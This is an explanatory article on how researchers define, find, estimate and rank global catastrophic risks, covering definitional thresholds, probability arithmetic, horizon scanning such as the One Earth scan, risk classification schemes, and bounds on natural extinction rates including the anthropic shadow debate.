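# How researchers find, estimate and rank neglected global catastrophic risks

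## What global catastrophic risks are and who assesses them

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously harms humanity or civilisation worldwide. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a supervolcanic eruption and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence are common examples. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a small field have tried to work out which of these risks deserve attention, how probable they are and how much harm they would do. Governments, UN bodies and medical researchers have more recently taken up the same questions.

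### Definitions and thresholds

Researchers have no single agreed definition of "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a statistical review of the field's publications, gives the common definitions. A global catastrophic risk is the risk that a significant fraction of all humans die, or that well-being falls significantly on a global scale. An existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a catastrophe of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship, so an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone.

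American law defines existential risk more narrowly than many researchers do. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as part of that year's defence bill, and its definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act defines existential risk only as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", so a permanent world dictatorship, which many researchers consider an existential catastrophe, is at most a global catastrophic one under the Act. Global catastrophic risk covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The summary of an earlier Senate version in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) has "harm, set back, or destroy".

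The Act also uses a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", and lists examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. A threat can qualify by destroying "critical infrastructure". Congress took that phrase from an older statute about systems vital to the United States, so a literal reading would count the collapse of the American power grid alone as a global threat.

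None of these definitions contains a number, so anyone estimating a probability has to choose a threshold, and assessors have chosen very different ones. Cremades (2026) is an author of a horizon scan, a structured search by experts for overlooked issues, published in the journal *One Earth* in November 2026. He puts its threshold at the death of roughly a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of systems such as food, energy or governance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts, used a far lower threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used one between these two. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, whose October 2026 report Anderson (2026) covered in *Is The World Ending?* for Health Policy Watch, used a different unit, the disability-adjusted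 life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

| Assessment | What counts as catastrophic | Deaths, in a world of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan, as Cremades describes it | Death of a quarter of humanity, or severe disruption of vital systems | About 2 billion |
| Forecasting tournament of 2022 | Death of more than 10% of humans within five years | About 800 million |
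| AI study by Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation | 1 million |
| Lancet Commission, as Anderson reports it | At least 1 billion DALYs lost by 2100 | No fixed number |

The death-toll thresholds in the horizon scan and the AI study differ by a factor of two thousand. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 6% of the world's population, which counts as a catastrophe in the AI study but not in the tournament. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, enough to meet the AI study's financial threshold. In a footnote to that study, Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent. For example, an authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" therefore means something quite different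 in the AI study than in the tournament, and anyone comparing the two figures should point this out.

The Lancet threshold differs in size, and it also covers burdens that accumulate year by year, whereas most of the field studies events. COVID-19 led to the loss of about 500 million healthy life-years (measured in DALYs), and the threshold is equivalent to two such pandemics over 75 years. Obesity far exceeds it, with 23 billion DALYs that the commission thinks policy could still prevent. Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the commission, called its definition "deliberately inclusive".

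### Probability and consequence

Assessors use "risk" to mean a combination of how probable an event is and how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. An event with a 0.1% chance each year of killing two billion people has an expected toll of 0.001 × 2 billion, or two million deaths a year. An event with a 10% annual chance of killing one million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths a year. The first event is therefore the larger risk by a factor of twenty on this measure, even though it almost certainly will not happen next year. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, recommends setting priorities by this kind of likelihood-weighted impact.

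Multiplying likelihood by consequences loses information, though. Two million expected deaths a year could mean a steady annual loss or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a quarter of humanity, and a government would prepare differently for each. This is a good reason to estimate likelihood and consequences separately, as the 2022 Act requires for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years.

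Small annual probabilities also add up to large ones over time. Suppose an event has the same probability *p* every year, and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. At 1% a year it is about 63%. Adding up the yearly chances would give 100% in the second case, because adding is roughly right only while the total is small. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used the same formula for natural pandemics. It counted four large ones in the past hundred years (COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenzas of 1957 and 1968), which suggests 4% a year, or 33.5% over ten years. The group took this as a starting point, and its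 combined forecast was lower, at 22%.

The formula can also be rearranged to convert a long-run probability *P* into an annual one: *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) in the 2022 tournament gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If the annual risk is constant over those 78 years, it is about 0.12%.

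Spreading the risk evenly across the century is a strong assumption, since few people would say that the chance of nuclear war was the same in 1962 as in 1995. When the annual probability changes, the assessor has to multiply together each year's chance of avoiding catastrophe and subtract the result from one. Twenty years at 1% followed by eighty at 0.1% gives a 24.5% risk for the century. If the assessor is unsure of *p* and thinks it equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year, the right century figure is the average of the two century results, about 36%. Averaging the annual figures first, to 0.55%, and then converting gives 42%, which is too high.

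Consequences are also hard to estimate, because the harm depends on more than the triggering event. Jehn and colleagues report that recent work increasingly splits risk into four parts, as disaster researchers already do: the hazard itself, the people and systems exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. An assessor who looked only at the size of volcanic eruptions, for example, would miss some of the danger. In a study included in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole mapped active volcanoes against the places where the world's manufacturing and transport are concentrated. They concluded that a fairly modest eruption near one of these places could do harm on a global scale.

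### What makes a risk neglected

A neglected risk gets little research, money or policy attention compared with its expected harm. An obscure risk isn't necessarily neglected, since it may get little attention because it is tiny. Famous risks can also be neglected. Most people have heard of biological weapons, but in 2020 the organisation that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, had an annual budget of $1.4 million. Neglect is hard to measure because the comparison needs an estimate of expected harm, which nobody knows well.

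Attention to a risk is also hard to measure. When Jehn and colleagues grouped the field's literature by shared references, they found clusters on AI, climate change and pandemics but none on nuclear war. Their search caught only documents containing the phrases "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", which many nuclear specialists probably don't use. The missing cluster therefore does not show that scholars ignore nuclear war, but it suggests that the people who know most about one of the gravest hazards discuss it separately from the rest of the field.

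Such risks fall between disciplines partly because most sciences of risk learn from repeated events. Actuaries have death records and epidemiologists have outbreaks, but there is no series of events that killed a quarter of humanity to study, and no one can run the experiment. Even the Lancet Commission, whose other co-chair directs an institute that specialises in measuring disease and death, had to rely on expert opinion and superforecasters to estimate the chance of extinction. In the same anthology, Adrian Currie argues that scientific incentives also hinder the work, because they favour cautious research on likely hypotheses when this subject needs people to explore many unlikely ones. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, an article in *BMJ Global Health*, notes that these risks remain largely outside mainstream public health, although the harm they threaten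 is illness and death.

Funding faces a different obstacle because protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays. If a country with 4% of the world's people funds a safeguard alone, it pays the full cost, but only about 4% of the lives saved are in that country. Future generations would also benefit but cannot contribute.

The 2022 Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks. They must consult designees from a list of seventeen entries, which includes the National Security Adviser, NASA, the Treasury and the Army Corps of Engineers and ends with any other stakeholders the two officials think appropriate. The first report was due by December 2023, with a new one every ten years after that. According to The Honest Broker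 (2024), the newsletter of the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., the department published the first report around the end of October 2024, about ten months late. Ten years is also a long gap between reports for any hazard that depends on fast-moving technology.

### How separate worries became one field

For most of the twentieth century, each hazard had its own specialists and campaigners, who lacked the idea that these hazards formed a single class of problem. After 1945, atomic scientists, Bertrand Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament warned about nuclear weapons. Climate change later became a second widely recognised global threat.

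The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the university closed in 2024. He and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which brought the broader term "global catastrophic risk" into use and covered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was founded in the United States in 2011, followed by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The financier László Szombatfalvy set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, and its regular surveys continue with *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026).

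These origins still influence the field. According to Beard and Hobson, the first people to bring the separate concerns together were transhumanists, who hope that technology will transform the human condition. They feared that uncontrolled AI would destroy both that prospect and humanity. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, later brought money and researchers. Beard and Hobson think the field still has an "arguably disproportionately" strong focus on AI and biotechnology. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp go further in their chapter of the anthology, calling the original approach elitist and limited in its methods.

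The field has since grown and spread out. Jehn and colleagues count about 10 documents a year in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, though some of those mention the subject only in passing. Most of the work still comes from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors writes much of it. Early research studied hazards one at a time, an approach that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sets out most clearly. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) offered an alternative that guided much of the Cambridge centre's later research. It starts from the systems that a catastrophe would break and the safeguards that would have to fail, and this can show that quite different hazards share a weak point.

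Official bodies began assessing these risks in the 2020s. Besides the American Act, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council published a briefing note in 2023 on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential, and then commissioned a longer review. The Lancet Commission dates from December 2022. The announcement by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME, 2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance, and left room for other threats that might emerge. It did not list AI, but in the finished report, the malicious use of AI and nuclear war are the only two threats that the commission thinks could cause human extinction this century.

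### The steps of an assessment

These groups have four tasks. They look for risks, including ones that no academic field covers. They estimate how probable each risk is, using past frequencies where these exist and otherwise models of how a disaster could unfold. Where there is too little evidence for this, they use a formal procedure to elicit probabilities from experts, so that the most outspoken expert does not determine the estimate. Finally, they rank the risks.

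Few projects do all four. The 2026 horizon scan found issues and ranked them by expert score, while the 2022 tournament started with a given list of hazards and focused on estimating their probabilities. Not everyone accepts that ranking should be the goal. Beard and Hobson report that people constantly ask them what to worry about most, but they distrust the question because it assumes that surviving a catastrophe depends on predicting exactly which one will come.

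## Finding risks that have been overlooked

Researchers can't estimate or rank a risk until someone has identified it. One way to find overlooked risks is to list every possible crisis. *What could go wrong?* (Jehn, 2025), a review of catastrophe lists, reports that Tähtinen and two colleagues read 1,714 documents and interviewed 54 experts to compile a list of 153 possible crises. The list ranges from pandemics to a lack of broadband, so a government can't do much with it until someone picks out the crises that matter.

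Horizon scans are more selective, because a panel of experts scores the issues its members propose. Researchers can also break catastrophes into components and look for combinations that nobody has studied.

### How a horizon scan works

The usual protocol comes from conservation science. William Sutherland of Cambridge and his colleagues first used it in 2009 to look for emerging threats and opportunities for wildlife, and have run a scan every year since. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes the procedure and the biases that can affect it.

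The organisers of a scan first choose a guiding question, a time horizon and the scope of the field. The wording of these choices affects what people submit, and the scope can easily be too broad. The US Forest Service planned a scan on "natural resources and the environment", found in a pilot that this was too broad, and narrowed it to forests.

The organisers then invite about 25 experts from around the world. Choosing the panel probably matters more than any later step, because an issue that no panellist comes across can't reach the list. When researchers run the scan, scholars tend to be over-represented, and language barriers keep other people out. Wintle and colleagues want panellists who think differently from one another, and consider demographic diversity a good proxy for that. They also suggest an open online call to reach people outside the organisers' circles.

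Over several months, each panellist searches papers, reports, websites and conferences, then emails the facilitator two to five short summaries. A good candidate is novel, plausible and potentially high-impact. The facilitator circulates the summaries without names so that a panellist's reputation doesn't affect how the others judge a suggestion. Anonymity doesn't broaden the search, though, and people tend to search in their usual places.

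Software can cover far more text than a panel, but most tools search by keyword, so they work best when someone already knows roughly what to look for. For example, a biosecurity system that the Australian government has used since 2006 found a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm. The farm had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France, and further searches showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Australia responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Language models can now search by meaning, which reduces the reliance on keywords, but a model trained on published text may have the same blind spots as the people who wrote it.

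Once the summaries are in, every panellist scores every issue anonymously, and the facilitator keeps roughly twice as many issues as the final list will hold. In Wintle and colleagues' experience, panellists drift towards important issues that are already well known. One remedy is to ask each panellist whether they had heard of an issue before, and to drop the familiar ones.

Average scores can also hide disagreement. Suppose four experts rank three issues. Two of them choose the order A, B, C and the other two choose C, B, A. All three issues have the same average rank, as if the panel had no preference, when in fact it has split into two camps. Wintle and colleagues suggest checking for this with a statistic called Kendall's *W*, which for *m* experts and *n* issues (with no tied ranks) is

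*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

To find *S*, the analyst adds up each issue's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, squares the differences and sums the squares. In the example every total is 8, so *S* and *W* are both zero. If all four experts had agreed, the totals would be 4, 8 and 12, *S* would be 32 and *W* would be 1. A low *W* deserves attention in a search for overlooked risks, because an issue that two specialists find alarming and nobody else understands can easily rank below one that everybody finds fairly worrying.

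Each panellist next investigates about five of the shortlisted issues, never their own and usually outside their specialism, in the hope that outsiders will bring fewer preconceptions and that specialists will speak up anyway. The whole group then meets to discuss every issue, still without knowing who proposed it. Among other things, they check whether each issue is new or an old one presented differently. Because confident speakers can sway the discussion, the panellists then score the issues a second time individually.

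The 15 issues with the highest scores make the published list. The list stops at 15 mainly because a busy policymaker may only have time to read 15 to 20 half-page summaries, so the difference between the 15th issue and the 16th may mean very little.

### The One Earth scan

Sutherland and Giuseppe Dal Prá led the *One Earth* scan of global catastrophic risks. Dal Prá founded the Odyssean Institute, a small charity that has worked on systemic and cascading risks since 2022. The team carried out the scan and released a preprint in 2024, so the list was more than two years old when the journal published it in November 2026.

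In a spring 2024 funding request, the Odyssean Institute described a study in which 33 experts would consider "new and neglected systemic tipping points" that could make essential systems fail in a cascade. Jehn, who took part, says there were 32 scientists. They submitted 96 issues and kept 15, or about 16%, which is within the 10–30% that Wintle and colleagues consider typical.

An issue qualified if it was an emerging or neglected contributor to a global catastrophe, so the panel could choose a weakness that would not kill anyone by itself. Jehn writes that the final 15 issues were those most panellists thought most important. If that wording is exact, the scan departed from the advice of Wintle and colleagues, who prefer panels to judge something less subjective, such as the chance that an issue will pass some threshold by a given date. Dal Prá also told potential funders that his team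 had changed the usual timeline and methods, so the panel may not have followed every step of Sutherland's protocol.

The table gives the issues in the order that Cremades reports, with the reasons for concern condensed from Jehn's descriptions.

| Rank | Issue | Why it could contribute to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in nuclear weapons systems | Faster decisions with less human oversight, and new openings for cyberattack |
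| 2 | State capacity deficits | Debt, distrust and instability leave governments less able to respond |
| 3 | Cascading failures of global food systems | A crop failure, war or supply disruption sets off further failures and leads to famine |
| 4 | Climate-driven displacement | Warming pushes nearly a third of humanity outside the climates people have historically lived in |
| 5 | Unclear future of the ocean carbon sink | The ocean may absorb less carbon dioxide and heat, which would speed up warming |
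| 6 | Declining epistemic robustness | Societies become worse at working out what is true, and so at coordinating |
| 7 | Supercharged surveillance states | Facial recognition, biometrics and social media monitoring could make social control permanent |
| 8 | AI in bioengineering arms races | More people can design proteins and viral vectors, with a risk of accidents or deliberate use |
| 9 | Collapse of the truth in the age of AI | Generative AI makes it harder to tell fact from fiction |
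| 10 | Instability and collisions in Earth's orbit | Debris from one collision causes others, until low orbit becomes unusable |
| 11 | Collapse of trade networks | The loss of key hubs leads to export bans and conflict over resources |
| 12 | Political radicalisation driven by ecological destabilisation | Environmental threats push people towards authoritarian views, which make those threats harder to deal with |
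| 13 | Large-scale heat stress | At 2–3°C of warming, much of the tropics faces extreme heat for large parts of the year |
| 14 | Autonomous weapons without adequate oversight | The line between war and peace blurs, and countries may escalate by accident |
| 15 | Termination shock | If solar geoengineering starts and then suddenly stops, temperatures jump |

Some of these issues are hard to tell apart. The sixth and ninth both concern people's ability to know what is true, and the panel might have ranked them differently as a single entry. The issues also vary a lot in scope. Satellite collisions are a fairly specific problem, whereas weak state capacity could worsen almost any other problem.

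Cremades counts five issues that centre on AI and six on climate change, and he notes that nearly all the issues depend on whether institutions have the capacity and legitimacy to respond. He concludes that the biggest dangers share drivers and cascade into one another, so governments should work on those drivers instead of tackling threats one at a time. He may well be right, but the scan is weak evidence that the dangers cascade, because the organisers had asked the panel for things that could cause cascading failures.

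The 2020 bioengineering scan applied the same general method as the *One Earth* scan to a much narrower field. Luke Kemp, who took part in both, led it, and Sutherland and Wintle were among his co-authors. Its 38 participants looked for opportunities as well as threats and settled on 20 issues, including gene drives in agriculture and malicious uses of neurochemicals. Issues within one field are easier to compare, and specialists can judge them in detail. The *One Earth* panel gave bioengineering one place out of 15, and tied it to AI. But a bioengineering panel has no reason to bring up fragile trade hubs or a weakening ocean carbon sink, so there is a case for running a broad scan as well.

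### Finding gaps by classification

A scan can only find what its panellists think of. Avin and colleagues offer a more systematic search in their 2018 classification, which describes a catastrophe by three components:

- **The critical system that breaks.** This is any system whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The seven groups are physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological.
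- **The way the harm spreads worldwide.** It can spread through natural processes of global reach, through human networks such as air travel, or through replicators, which copy themselves.
- **The failure to prevent or mitigate it.** People can fail as individuals, in their dealings with one another, within institutions, or at a level above any single institution.

One example is a pandemic that begins with an accidental release from a laboratory. The pathogen damages anatomical systems, meaning human bodies. It is a biological replicator, and transport networks, air and water spread it further. Failures could occur at several levels: a worker may lack skill or misjudge the danger, the laboratory may have too few staff or bad incentives, and there may be too little outside monitoring and enforcement. A pandemic that starts because governments spent too little on veterinary surveillance would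 be classified the same way by system and spread, but it needs quite a different remedy.

A researcher can look for gaps by keeping some components and changing others. For example, keeping the replicator but changing its target from human bodies to an ecological system could give a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents, which Avin and colleagues mention in passing. A panel without a fish biologist probably wouldn't propose it. Taking one entry from each list gives 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations, and real catastrophes can involve several entries at once. The paper places only eight example scenarios in the scheme, which leaves many combinations to explore.

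Some empty cells may represent combinations that are physically impossible or harmless, rather than neglected risks. The scheme contains no probabilities, so experts still have to judge each candidate. Avin and colleagues recommend recruiting groups of experts to fill in the classification, which again raises the problem of who is on the panel. They found the third component difficult to tabulate and published tables only for the first two. They accept that even a complete search could not rule out surprises.

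The scheme also reveals a problem with the *One Earth* ranking, which ranks as separate risks some items that could be parts of the same one. The food system (ranked third) is a critical system, trade networks (eleventh) can spread harm, and weak state capacity (second) is a failure of prevention or mitigation. A single famine could involve all three.

Both methods identify food supply as a concern. Avin and colleagues observe that an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation, so ways of producing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than any one of those hazards would justify on its own. Cremades reports that food security is central to many of the links between issues in the *One Earth* scan. This agreement is some evidence that food supply matters, but it is weaker because Sutherland worked on both studies.

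### Checking whether a scan was right

Researchers have rarely checked how a scan's topics later developed. Sutherland and colleagues did so for their 2009 conservation list. They reviewed developments in each of the 15 topics, counted mentions in scientific journals and the news before and after the scan, and asked experts to score how much each topic's importance had changed. Five topics had clearly grown, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had produced little effect.

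The panel identified microplastics and synthetic meat before most conservation professionals had heard of them. In 2010, a year after the scan, a survey of conservation organisations found that 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat.

It is harder to say how good a result five out of 15 is. A fair test would also follow the issues the panel rejected, because if a third of those grew too, the scoring added nothing. It would also look for important developments that nobody submitted. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that this work has yet to be done.

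The *One Earth* list will be harder to check. It covers contributors to catastrophes that may never happen, and a correct warning can look like a false alarm if governments act on it. An entry such as "state capacity deficits" also has no date or measurable threshold, so it is unclear what would prove it wrong. The organisers of a future scan could fix this by attaching an indicator to each issue, such as the number of satellite collisions by 2035, and asking the panel for a probability.

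Cremades does point to developments between the scan and its publication: record heat during a strong El Niño, more surveillance infrastructure, autonomous weapons in active conflicts, and closed chokepoints that threaten trade in food and fertiliser. These fit the scan's list, but he chose them afterwards and didn't report on the issues where little had changed. Some of the trends were also under way by 2024. According to Jehn's summary, the preprint already described a rapid proliferation of autonomous weapons. The trade closures are more impressive, because disruption at a few key points was a fairly specific concern.

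The panel may also have missed at least one risk. Its 15 issues don't include mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), which a group of scientists warned about in December 2024. Either nobody on the panel submitted it or the others voted it down, and each fault would need a different remedy. Organisers can show outsiders which happened by publishing every submission, as the organisers of a scan of Antarctic science did with about 1,000 proposed questions.

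### New risks or the panel's own interests

Much of the *One Earth* list was familiar to specialists. Avin and colleagues, including Sutherland, had used termination shock and weaponised AI as examples in 2018, and said they chose scenarios that were already familiar. Eleven of the 15 issues concern AI or climate change, which the field already studied heavily.

The panel was also close to its organiser. At least five of the preprint's authors had roles at the Odyssean Institute: Dal Prá, a trustee, a member of the core team and two academic advisers. Wintle is an adviser there too. In an earlier funding pitch for the institute, *exploring novel approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk through policy*, Dal Prá wrote that he and Christopher Chan, the core team member, were working on a paper about trade routes after a nuclear war. The collapse of trade networks came eleventh in the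 scan. The method relies on people proposing what they know about, so this doesn't show that the two pushed the issue through. It does suggest that a different circle of experts would have produced a different list. Giving a second, independent panel the same question would test this.

Defenders of scanning answer the complaint about novelty well when they point out that governments can ignore a risk that specialists know well. Jehn cites a 2020 search of the UN Digital Library by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, in which nuclear war made up 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk. AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes received little or no attention. The *One Earth* team looked for "emerging or neglected" contributors, and most of those it listed are better described as neglected than as emerging.

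Defenders of horizon scanning can also argue that accuracy is the wrong standard. *Risks on the horizon*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents foresight as a way to prepare for unexpected developments that ordinary risk assessment may miss. Early warnings have little evidence behind them almost by definition, so a panel that waited for proof would find very little. This is a good reason to use scanning to list issues for investigation, but a much weaker reason to trust the order of the list. A government that moved money from the ninth issue to the first because of the ranking would be relying on judgements that nobody has checked.

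The Odyssean Institute now combines expert exercises with public deliberation, which it hopes will limit the influence of vested interests. Its current project began in February 2026 with experts on AI risk and moved on to a citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, due to finish in November. Members of the assembly may well weigh the issues differently from the experts, but they start from the experts' findings, so they could easily miss an issue that the experts overlooked.

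## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

Humans have never gone extinct, so researchers can't estimate the risk of extinction by counting past cases. They have to use other evidence, such as how long humanity has survived, smaller disasters, or the separate failures that would have to coincide. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, the estimate rested at least partly on opinion without direct support from data or a model.

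They also rated the methods informally on four criteria. The table gives their ratings for methods that don't rely mainly on opinion.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
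| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his reply to Beard and colleagues' review, that the methods that give better results are harder to use. An earlier evaluation, Tonn and Stiefel's *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), found that no published estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method. It recommended using several methods and showing all the results to a panel of experts. Beard and colleagues worry that such a panel would blend approaches that are more informative when kept separate.

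### Counting the years without an event

The simplest estimate needs only the number of years in which an event could have happened and didn't. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes some 80 years. With a constant annual probability *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An analyst can then ask how large *p* could be before such a long quiet spell became surprising. Setting the chance at 5% gives

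(1 − *p*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3.7%

Statisticians have a shortcut for this upper 95% bound, the rule of three, which is simply 3/*n*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

The 3.7% bound is about the highest annual risk that fits the record, not an estimate of the actual risk. Much lower risks fit the record better. At 0.1% a year, for example, the chance of 80 years without the event would have been 92%.

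To get a single best estimate, the analyst has to assume how plausible each value of *p* was before seeing any data. Under Laplace's rule, every value from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely. The analyst then weights each value by how well it fits the record and takes the average, which is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without an event. For 80 years that is 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that, 0.6%, from the same 80 years.

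Laplace's assumptions give a 55% chance of nuclear use over a century. Compounding the 1.2% annual estimate would give 71%, which is too high because each further year without nuclear use would lower the estimate for the years after it.

Both calculations assume a constant risk, so they are of little use when conditions change. Beard and colleagues discuss arguments that the risk has fallen and that it has risen. Ron Fouchier points out that laboratories have become safer over time, so old accident records may overstate the present danger. David Manheim argues that air travel, megacities and factory farming may have made pandemics more likely than in the past. New technologies have hardly any record to use. Three years without a disaster give an upper bound of 63% a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate.

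Near misses can add some information. Gordon Woo, whom Beard and colleagues also cite, recommends including them because a short record will usually contain no rare events. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, a century of observation has a 67% chance of recording no impact. But if astronomers had seen 40 such asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre during that century, they could still estimate the probability. A target with ten times the Earth's radius has a hundred times the area, so (ignoring gravity) about one in a hundred asteroids that come this close should hit the Earth, which gives an estimate of 0.4% a year. Geometry can't supply this fraction for nuclear crises, so somebody has to guess how close each miss was.

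A loose bound can be enough for some purposes. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that a cost-benefit analysis needs a fairly accurate probability, but setting priorities only requires knowing which risk is more likely. Groups that want to work together may need only a bound they can all accept.

### Human survival as evidence

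The same reasoning gives much tighter results when the period without an event is very long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied it to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the extinction rate *μ* is constant, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). A species would have a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, and a one-in-a-million chance if it were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider the annual risk of extinction from natural causes almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000, or roughly 0.01% per century.

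This method usefully covers natural hazards nobody has discovered yet. It also agrees fairly well with other evidence. The highest of the mammal extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 per million species-years, well within the bound from 200,000 years. Most supervolcanic eruptions probably don't threaten extinction, so their frequency probably doesn't conflict with the bound. One study estimates that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, but people lived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

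The bound only covers risks that have stayed constant or fallen. It does not cover engineered pathogens, and modern conditions could make a natural hazard worse, for example if a government mistook a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their loosest bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is their assumption, so this comparison is much weaker than the bound.

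A well-known objection is that people can only observe a history that their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that past records therefore understate the frequency of the deadliest events. In their example, an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories contain no eruption, and another 5% contain one that people survive. Survivors will therefore find an eruption in 5 out of 55 histories, or about 9%, although the true probability is 50%.

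Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the objection by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as acquiring language or science, before anyone could study the past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate, because the survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly be people who developed quickly and would see a short past. The bounds fail only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe.

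Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous world would see unusually few eruptions. But survival is also evidence that the world is not so dangerous, and the two effects cancel. The eruption example can show this. Suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. The probability of that record is

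- 11 × 0.5¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.05% if the true chance is 50% per period
- 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 3.9% if the true chance is 1 in 11

The record favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1. The 0.1 probability of surviving the eruption appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike people on Earth, she could have discovered that everyone there had died. But she has the same geological record as they do, and Thomas sees no reason why the two should draw different conclusions from it. His argument depends, however, on the disputed philosophical question of how people should reason about chance when they are uncertain which observer they are. If he is right, the original figures for the natural extinction bound stand, and if he is wrong, they probably change by less than a factor of two.

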